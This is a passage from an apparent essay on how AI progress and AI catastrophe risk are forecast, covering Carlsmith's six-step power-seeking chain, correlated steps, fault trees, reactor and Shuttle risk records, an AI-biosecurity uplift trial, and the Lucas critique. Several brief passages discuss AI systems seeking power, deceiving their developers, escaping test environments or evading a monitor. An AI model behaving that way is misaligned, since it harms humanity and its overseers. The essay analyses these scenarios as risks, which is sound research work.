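The best exception is a study of forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last outcomes were known in 2022.

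In forecasts about nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the generalists 0.057 (lower is better). Nearly all of the difference was in discrimination, the ability to tell cases where change would happen from cases where it wouldn't, at which the specialists were twice as good. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change as its forecast for every country, though nobody could have known that frequency at the time. In forecasts about borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast as they did for nuclear weapons.

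This is impressive for forecasts of up to 25 years, but the sample is tiny. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them specialists. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the specialists' success consists largely of having identified those three as risks. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits and see the study mainly as a way to start a conversation.

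This study's findings are hard to apply to AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly, with at most a quarter of cases changing in 25 years, whereas leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two. The nuclear specialists could also draw on causes that last for decades, such as a country's reactors and its enemies. The study might support a 25-year forecast of which countries will be able to make advanced chips, but it gives little support to a median date of 2050 for AGI.

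### One correlated error or the wrong method

Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations people in the field give for the recent underestimates. One is bad luck. Progress in different AI abilities is correlated, so forecasters who misjudged the general pace from 2022 to 2026 were wrong about all of them at once. The other is that good forecasters' usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it a little for the case at hand, fails for AI. People who reasoned from a big idea such as scaling laws may have done better.

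The strength of the evidence from the tournament's four AI outcomes depends on whether they were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about one in 32,000, which is too low to put down to bad luck. If all four depended only on the pace of AI progress, the chance of all four happening could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the separate probabilities, and bad luck would be a plausible explanation. Similarly, the results favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they all moved together.

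Superforecasters were too low in Steinhardt's first and second contests, in the 2022 tournament, and on the panel's questions in 2025 and 2026, and each repeat makes luck a less plausible explanation. If errors in either direction were equally likely and independent from year to year, five years in a row on the same side would happen one time in 16. But the years aren't independent, because the faster trend that began in 2024 caused several of the misses, and the forecasts from 2022 that came due in 2025 cover much of the same period.

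The time-horizon forecasts are harder to excuse, because METR had already published the trend. Forecasters could have done better just by extending it, without scaling laws or any other big idea, but their medians fell below even its slowest version. This suggests that the problem is which base rate forecasters use, not the use of base rates in general. Forecasting from how often AI has reached famous milestones gives a low base rate and has worked badly, while forecasting from how fast scores have been rising, which also uses past frequencies, has worked fairly well. The AI Digest respondents, many of whom extrapolated, came close on most benchmarks.

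A year of slow progress would help show why superforecasters' forecasts have been too low, since anyone who predicts fast progress looks skilled in a fast year. If superforecasters then overestimated progress as often as they had underestimated it, their earlier errors would look like one long run of bad luck. If they still underestimated it after years of seeing the results, their method would be at fault. Organisers could learn faster by randomly assigning skilled forecasters to start either from measured trends or from how often milestones are reached, and scoring both groups on the same questions. They should include questions that don't all depend on the same models improving, such as those about chip production and robot sales.

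Better AI forecasters may still have this problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster told to assume fast progress raises all its estimates about AI without really working out what would follow.

More of the 2022 tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

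## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

Nobody can check a probability of extinction against outcomes, so readers have to judge it by the forecaster's method. Many forecasters name a number that feels right. Most of those who explain their reasoning use one of two methods. Some list the steps that lead to the catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. Others adapt the method engineers use to estimate how often a reactor or rocket will fail from how often its parts fail.

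### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known calculation of the first kind. He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control.

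The AI in his argument has to be better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. It must also make and carry out plans, and understand what it could do with power over people.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
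| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. He didn't publish new numbers for the steps, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Raising both of the 40% steps to 57% would alone have brought the total above 10%.

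The table also gives a rough idea of how much a capability forecast contributes to a catastrophe forecast. If the first step were certain, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Most of the doubt is in the third, fourth and fifth steps, which concern how hard AI is to control and how well people respond when it goes wrong. No benchmark measures those. (An early arrival might also make the later steps more likely, by leaving less time to prepare.)

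Small changes to every step make a big difference to the total:

| Probability of each of six steps | Product |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 65% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

Two people could both give every step a probability of at least 50% and still reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of sixteen. When Carlsmith used his own low and high values for the steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reports that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and he asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

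### Steps that go together

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls a famous failure of this method. In 2015 Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and given him a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and titotal thinks the likeliest mistake was to overlook how closely the stages were related. A candidate who gets through the early ones has probably shown some strength that will help him in the later ones.

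Estimating each step towards a catastrophe separately and multiplying the probabilities can greatly understate the risk when the steps tend to happen together. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of four steps towards catastrophe has a probability of 90%, and if it isn't, each has a probability of 10%. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives 6%, but the correct answer is 33%. To get 33% by multiplying, a forecaster would have to estimate each step's probability given that the earlier steps had happened, which is 50% for the first, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth.

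Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so his arithmetic is right. But he accepts that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and so may set the later probabilities too low.

People may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If someone never gives a step more than 90%, multiplying six steps gives at most 53%, and multiplying twelve gives at most 28%. An analyst could then roughly halve the estimated risk just by splitting each step in two.

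To test for this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six-step version. His better reply is that short arguments have the opposite fault, since someone who forecasts the conclusion directly may forget how many things have to go wrong first. titotal makes a similar point about elections. Outsiders do have to survive many stages, and a forecaster who ignored those stages would have overrated earlier candidates who led the polls for a few weeks and then faded.

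### Routes the chain leaves out

A chain gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, and there may be others. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second step, or a system that doesn't meet his definition might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore regards his total as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI by 2070, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also excludes harm from people who deliberately misuse AI.

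The combined chance of a catastrophe depends on how closely the routes to it are linked, as with the 18 risks in MIT FutureTech's study. A society that neglects one danger probably neglects others, and good safety research could close several routes at once.

The same habits of thought can also raise the estimate. Suppose a forecaster lists six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, and gives each an 80% chance. The chance of disaster is then 74%. Reluctance to go above 90% would exaggerate the danger here, because six near-certain safeguards rated at 90% each would still leave a 47% chance of disaster. It therefore helps to check whether a long list of conditions leads to disaster or to safety.

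Carlsmith answers the omission objection by saying that his steps cover his main uncertainties, and that he would be much less worried if any step turned out to be false. He also gives two reasons his estimate might be too high. His argument describes a quite specific future, and he suspects that visions of this type are generally wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with also already worry about AI. He tried to allow for both, but only "hazily".

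### When the mean and the median part

Carlsmith used a single number for each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a charitable fund's essay contest about AI, used a range for each step instead. Its author surveyed 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The steps resembled Carlsmith's, but the survey assumed that AGI had been invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe, or 29.6% for those 14 alone.

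The author then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers and repeat this 5,000 times. The mean of the results was 9.6%, but about half were below 3%. The headline figure was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%.

Why the results bunch at the low end is easier to see with two steps. Suppose each is equally likely to have a probability of 1%, 10% or 100%, independently of the other. There are nine combinations:

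| Product of the two steps | Combinations out of nine |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

The median is 1% and the mean is 13.7%. A single low probability makes the product of several probabilities small, and high ones can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. The mean is much higher than the median because of the few combinations in which every probability is high.

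Someone deciding whether to bet on the catastrophe should use the mean, because any of the nine combinations could be the true one. So the 1.6% at the top of the essay is not the survey's probability of catastrophe. The median indicates what kind of world we probably live in. The essay uses it well when it recommends research into whether the risk is high or low, since the two cases call for very different policies.

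A harder problem is that the computer mixed different people's answers. If an optimist gives 10% at all six steps and a pessimist gives 99%, multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of 2.6%, because most combinations take some answers from each person. Those combinations are very unlikely to be right if the two disagree about one underlying thing, such as how hard AI is to control. When the essay's author later kept each person's answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. The gap between mean and median is therefore real, but the mixing accounted for much of the fall in the mean.

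### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every estimate so far assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe, then:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

A safety report supplies only the first of these four quantities. The table applies the formula to one of the paper's examples, in the first row, and to four invented ones:

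| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000 | One in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| One in a million | 1% | One in 1,000 | 11 in a million | 11 times higher |
| 0.38% | 30% | 1% | 0.57% | 1.5 times higher |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 3.8% | About a quarter lower |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 9.5% | Nearly twice as high |

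In the first two rows, almost all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw, and the report's own calculation barely affects the total. Doubt raises tiny estimates because they have hardly any room to fall, but Ord and colleagues don't claim that it always raises a risk. With estimates like Carlsmith's, an error in the argument could move the total either way.

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. One statistical study that the paper cites estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospitals get between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill patients. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The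 bug in the AI 2027 forecasters' code was an error of the same general kind, and they also had strong reasons to get the calculation right.

The paper's main example is the safety of particle colliders. An influential analysis had put the risk that a collider in New York State would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis relied on about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed any other outcome. Their corrected limit was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. So an argument can have a serious flaw and still reach a reassuring conclusion that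 is roughly right.

One objection is that this reasoning can never end, since any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the problem. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have been destroyed. Black holes would be a danger only if all three arguments failed, which supports great but not unlimited confidence in the collider's safety. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to justify a number that small.

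Ord and colleagues' own argument might also be wrong. They allow a 90% chance that the report's estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value, but the remaining 10% still brings the total probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which usually has to be estimated without any evidence. A guess of 5% may seem modest, but it can be far too high. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. He says 5% because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. A reader who finds a mistake in a safety report is left with whatever they had reason to believe before reading it. For colliders, that was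 presumably a very small risk, but for AI, people's starting points differ so much that they can't settle their dispute with the formula.

### Event trees and fault trees

For decades, engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters with a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut at a nuclear plant, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safeguard and works back through its possible causes. If the failure requires two independent faults together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either fault is enough, the engineer adds their probabilities and subtracts the small probability that both occur.

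In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500, and the plant loses all power once in 50,000 years. Suppose, however, that one power cut in 500 comes with a flood that disables both generators. The plant then loses all power about once in 8,300 years. The flood makes a total loss of power six times as likely as first calculated, even though the generator data were correct.

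Carlsmith's argument is in effect a single path through an event tree. Engineers can estimate failure rates for pumps, valves and generators by testing thousands of them, but nobody has comparable data on how often international AI agreements fail or how often companies fail to notice that a model is deceiving them. AI safeguards may also share causes of failure. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both might have the same blind spot.

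### The record in reactors and rockets

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group appointed by the commission reported that it couldn't tell whether this estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the stated margin of error was too small.

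The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's estimated rate implies about one meltdown. There have been at least five, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If they were independent, the chance of five or more at that rate would be about one in 270. But the three at Fukushima had a common cause, a tsunami that flooded nearly all of the plant's backup generators. Counting Fukushima as one accident, the chance of three or more is 8%, which casts some doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it. The study also covered only American designs, and American plants have had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one in that time would be about one in five.

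Half a century of reactor operation worldwide still hasn't shown clearly whether the 1975 estimate was wrong. The study's list of dangers has held up better. When designers worried mostly about the largest pipes breaking, the study drew attention to small leaks and operator errors, both of which contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

In an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about one in 100, and managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

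NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' estimate of the risk per flight implied a 39% chance of losing at least two, while the managers' estimate implied a chance of about one in a million. The engineers, who worked most closely with the hardware, came within a factor of two of the actual loss rate without an elaborate model, while the managers were off by a factor of over a thousand.

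In 2011 NASA used a full risk assessment to look back at the shuttle programme, and estimated that the risk of losing the crew fell from about one in ten on the early flights to about one in 90 by the end. If one in ten was right, the first 24 flights had only an 8% chance of all returning safely, as they did. Hindsight may have made the early flights look riskier than they were. Engineers may also have needed two accidents and 30 years of flights to learn which failures to include in the assessment.

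AI has no such record of accidents to learn from, and a catastrophe on the scale Carlsmith describes would allow no second attempt. But experience in both industries suggests looking at smaller failures. Forecasters could at least check their models of catastrophe against how often AI agents escape a test environment, or how often monitoring catches them.

### A model of biological misuse

People might use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, and past terrorist attacks provide some data for estimating the probability. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular pattern, with large attacks much rarer than small ones. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a three-in-a-billion chance of human extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal did this calculation to warn against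 such extrapolation. The data cover three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight bend in the fitted line could make the estimate a thousand times lower, and the line's slope has changed a good deal over the years. None of the attacks involved a technology that could do what people fear from future AI.

The alternative is to ask experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that would change if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The table separates what researchers measured from what they elicited, meaning that they asked people for a judgement:

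| Input | Median or result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without the AI ability | 0.3% | Elicited |
| Whether AI has the ability | Yes, since 2025 | Measured |
| Yearly risk with the ability | 1.5% | Elicited |
| Yearly risk with the ability and strong safeguards | 0.4% | Elicited |

If the yearly risks stayed constant, the chance of such an epidemic within ten years would be 3% without the AI ability and 14% with it. The only measured input, whether AI has this ability, determines which estimate applies but not how large either estimate is. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but it already had, which fits the general record of underestimating AI test scores.

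The fivefold increase matters most to a government, and part of it can be tested. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks of the kind involved in making a virus. Some had AI models from mid-2025 and the rest had only the internet. The researchers estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it.

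That uncertainty grows when a plan has several parts. Suppose that an attacker must complete five tasks and that AI multiplies the chance of success at each by the same amount:

| Effect on each task | Effect on all five |
|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 0.22 times |
| 1.4 times | 5.4 times |
| 2.62 times | 123 times |

These are not forecasts, and the last figure would be impossible for anyone whose initial chance of success was above 1%. But both the experts' factor of five and no effect at all fall well within the range. The trial's direct evidence on the complete sequence was also inconclusive. Four of the 77 people with AI finished it, compared with five of the 76 without.

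A bigger trial would be of limited help. If the interval is wide mainly because the trial had few participants, halving its width on a logarithmic scale would take about 600 people and might give a range from 1.0 to 1.9, which would barely establish that AI helps. By the time such a trial finished, newer models would have replaced the ones it tested. No laboratory trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, which is at least as important as how much AI helps them.

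### Harms nobody has listed

A tree, a chain or a survey can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think this is the central weakness of AI risk analysis. In *Dark Speculation*, they sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose a routine for moving events from the third group into the second.

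Their template is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In one year's scenario, a car bomb goes off at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. Each insurer has to work out what it would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Nothing like this has happened in Atlanta, but the scenario is detailed enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers are in the affected area.

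For AI, the procedure would go like this:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters keep revising their estimates in the light of real events.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an updated figure for that type of risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

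Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to be different people. That seems wise, since someone who has spent a month making a story convincing is badly placed to judge how likely it is. They also expect the exercise to calm some fears, because a vaguely imagined catastrophe may seem much less likely once someone has to spell out each event in it.

The simplest model assumes that catastrophes of a given type occur at random at a constant average rate, and that each causes a loss drawn from some distribution. The expected yearly loss is then the rate multiplied by the average loss. For example, a type of event that happens once in 1,000 years on average and costs $50 billion would add $50 million to the expected yearly loss. An agency could add up these figures across many types of event, as long as it counts no event under more than one type.

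The rate is harder to estimate than the losses. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate their own losses, which they can work out from their records, so it is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' task. They would have to guess the rate like everybody else, and no one could score their guesses for decades. A detailed scenario makes the rate even harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb at that corner on that Tuesday is practically zero, so the underwriters have to decide how many similar scenarios it represents, and their answer could change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

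The stories may be more useful than their probabilities. City officials who have read about the caesium bomb can check whether their hospitals could cope, whatever the probability of an attack. Carpenter and colleagues also cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have thought of a deadlier weapon, or of another way to use the model for mass harm. A routine that keeps producing new stories might answer this. But it can't show how many are still missing, and an estimate that covers every imagined catastrophe is still only a lower bound.

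## Causal reasoning without physical laws

Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, even though nobody has ever watched it happen, and few people object to their methods. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid impacts as an exception among extinction risks. Their reasons make a useful checklist for judging forecasts of AI risk.

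### Small impacts and large ones

Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, and the number falls steadily as the energy rises. A power law describes this kind of pattern:

$$N(E) = k\,E^{-b}$$

*N*(*E*) is the number of impacts a year with an energy of at least *E*, *k* is the number a year with at least one unit of energy, and *b* controls how fast impacts get rarer as energy increases. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that impacts of at least one kiloton happen four times a year and *b* is 0.9. An impact of at least 100 million kilotons, which might cause a global catastrophe, would then happen about once in 4 million years. If *b* were 0.8, it would happen about once in 600,000 years.

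So a small error in the slope matters a lot here, as it does when people extrapolate from terrorist attacks to human extinction. Scientists can trust the asteroid estimate more because they can check it in other ways. They count large asteroids directly with telescopes, and craters on the Moon record billions of years of impacts.

| What the estimate needs | Asteroid impact | Extinction from AI |
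|---|---|---|
| Many smaller cases of the same kind | Thousands of recorded impacts | Many incidents, but perhaps of a different kind |
| One scale from small to large | Energy | None agreed |
| A stable relation | Changes over millions of years | New systems every few months |
| A threshold for catastrophe | Known roughly, from physics | Unknown |
| An independent check | Telescopes and craters | None |
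| Outcomes that don't depend on the forecast | Yes, unless people deflect the asteroid | No, because companies and governments react |

Forecasts of AI capabilities do better on this list. Many models have been measured on METR's time horizon scale, and other benchmarks offer a partial check. But the trend sped up in 2024, and people react to it.

People can also use physics to decide what to do about an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to change its orbit, and the same laws of motion describe the asteroid's path with and without the collision. Governments have no comparable theory for predicting how much a safety law would reduce the risk from AI.

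### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people may estimate extinction risks for research or private decisions, but they object to governments basing policy on such estimates, because governments owe the public reasons when they restrict what people may do. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden everyone who benefits from such models. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

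Past cases help with a forecast only if they resemble the new one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes, which is good enough for setting prices. To forecast extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, past economic revolutions and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

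A forecaster's estimate can depend almost entirely on which past cases she counts. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, a traditional rule puts its probability in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If she counts 20 inventions that people feared would end humanity, none of which did, the rule gives 4.5% for the next one. If she counts 1,000 inventions of every kind, it gives 0.1%. But if she counts the other human species that once shared the planet with ours, such as the Neanderthals, the rule gives a high probability of extinction, because all of them have died out. Her lists of inventions are also biased, because nobody would be alive to count one that had ended humanity.

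The available theories for forecasting AI are weak. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor consider far less secure than the physics of asteroids. Even a correct figure for that computation would not help estimate the risk of loss of control.

Without physical laws to reason from, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation. For example, participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet because computers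 run better in the cold, or leave people alone because space has more resources.

A forecaster's record can sometimes justify trusting a forecast that comes without an explanation, but only on questions similar to those she has forecast before. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because predicting elections well is not evidence that she can predict alien landings.

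They are right that judgement can't create evidence, but they treat the three methods separately, and each might be stronger in combination with the others. The asteroid estimate already combines past cases with theory. The biosecurity experts who estimated the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic had a measured AI ability and a history of real epidemics to work with, though they still had to guess how much that ability affected the risk.

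### Forecasting wars without laws

Forecasters reply that someone always has to choose the reference class. Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, gives the example of Greece possibly leaving the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still look at how often negotiations fail, how often countries withdraw from international agreements, or how often they are forced to change currency. He thinks the same approach works even for shocks like the collapse of the Soviet Union.

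Forecasters can evidently produce useful probabilities without physical laws to reason from. No law of nature governs invasions, but in mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators still ruled an invasion out. Russia invaded on 24 February.

But those forecasters could also look at earlier wars, follow the news every day and learn from their results on hundreds of other questions. People forecasting extinction by 2100 lack most of these aids. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are calibrated on short, clearly defined questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

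Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, even though they had past benchmark scores to extrapolate from. This is some evidence that their geopolitical skill transfers poorly to AI, and there is little reason to expect it to transfer to extinction, for which they have much less data. Their success with wars and elections therefore provides very little support for their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk, though this doesn't show that the estimate is too low or too high.

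### Relations that survive intervention

A forecaster who predicts well may not know how to change the outcome. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent one. A policymaker needs a relation that still holds after someone deliberately changes one of its variables. Philosophers call such a relation invariant.

Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that a good explanation must rely on relations of this kind, using examples from both physics and economics. A relation can be invariant over a limited range. A spring stretches about twice as far under twice the weight, until the weight is heavy enough to ruin it. Anyone can use this rule to predict the effect of a slightly heavier weight, even though it is hardly a fundamental law. Similarly, a medical trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands how.

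Woodward (2023) acknowledges in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* that some philosophers think underlying laws and mechanisms explain causal claims better than interventions do, but he doesn't try to settle the dispute. Mechanisms matter in practice when conditions change. Suppose a company's experiments show that its monitoring catches 95% of rule-breaking by today's models. Unless the company knows why the monitoring works, it can't tell whether that figure will hold for a model that is much better at hiding what it does.

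### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they fitted equations to past data on spending, wages and prices and used them to simulate new policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these simulations could provide no useful information about what the policies would do. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, people change their decisions, and the old equations no longer hold.

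One of Lucas's examples is household spending. Suppose that people spend a share *k* of the income they expect to keep receiving, and save most of any windfall. An economist who compares spending with total income will find this slope:

$$\text{slope} = k \times \frac{\text{variance of lasting income}}{\text{variance of lasting income} + \text{variance of temporary income}}$$

If *k* is 0.9 and temporary income has twice the variance of lasting income, the slope is 0.3, so people seem to spend 30 cents of every extra dollar. The equation predicts spending well as long as the mixture of lasting and temporary changes stays the same. If the government then announces a permanent tax cut of $100 a year, the equation predicts $30 of extra spending a year, but people spend $90. If the government instead sends everyone a single payment of $100, the equation again predicts $30, but people spend only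 a few dollars that year.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, partly, he thought, because forecasters kept adjusting the equations to fit their latest errors. He pointed out that a model adjusted this way can have small errors next quarter but unlimited uncertainty in the long run. The same concern applies to recalculating the doubling time of AI time horizons after every few releases.

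Lucas's critics reasonably asked for evidence. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found almost none with data supporting his critique. Lubik and Surico say the critique is largely uncontested in theory but note a surprising lack of empirical support in the literature. Lucas's followers tried to solve the problem he raised by modelling people's expectations directly, but Estrella and Fuhrer found that some of these models may be less stable than older, purely backward-looking ones.

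The dispute was also about what happened in the 1970s, when American unemployment and inflation rose together, although the Keynesian models had implied that one would fall as the other rose. According to *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015), the Keynesian economists whom Lucas had attacked tested whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour, and generally blamed other causes.

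So a relation may well survive a policy change, and whether it does is an empirical question. It is more likely to survive a small change that resembles earlier ones than a drastic one. AI companies have already dealt with limits on chip exports, and data from those years might help predict the effect of slightly tighter limits, but nobody has data on a worldwide ban on large training runs.

### Scaling laws and future discoveries

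Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, partly pass the test for invariance. Researchers choose how much compute to use and then measure the loss, so the data come from interventions. Sarma and colleagues note that the relation has held over several orders of magnitude, but they rate its continuation as only a "medium" signal of when AGI will arrive, because new designs, training methods or measures of performance might break it. They also cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

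A scaling law is therefore like the rule for the spring. A company can use it to predict the loss of a somewhat larger training run, provided the company doesn't change its methods much. The law is much less useful for predicting what the model will be able to do, and it doesn't cover how people will use the model.

Trends over time are less suitable for causal forecasts. Suppose that time horizons double every four months because effective compute grows tenfold a year, with a factor of 4 from more computing power and 2.5 from better algorithms. If a treaty froze computing power and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise to about ten months. If the freeze also left researchers short of chips for experiments, and algorithms improved half as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would rise to about twenty months. The past trend fits both assumptions about algorithmic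 progress equally well because no such freeze has happened.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow.

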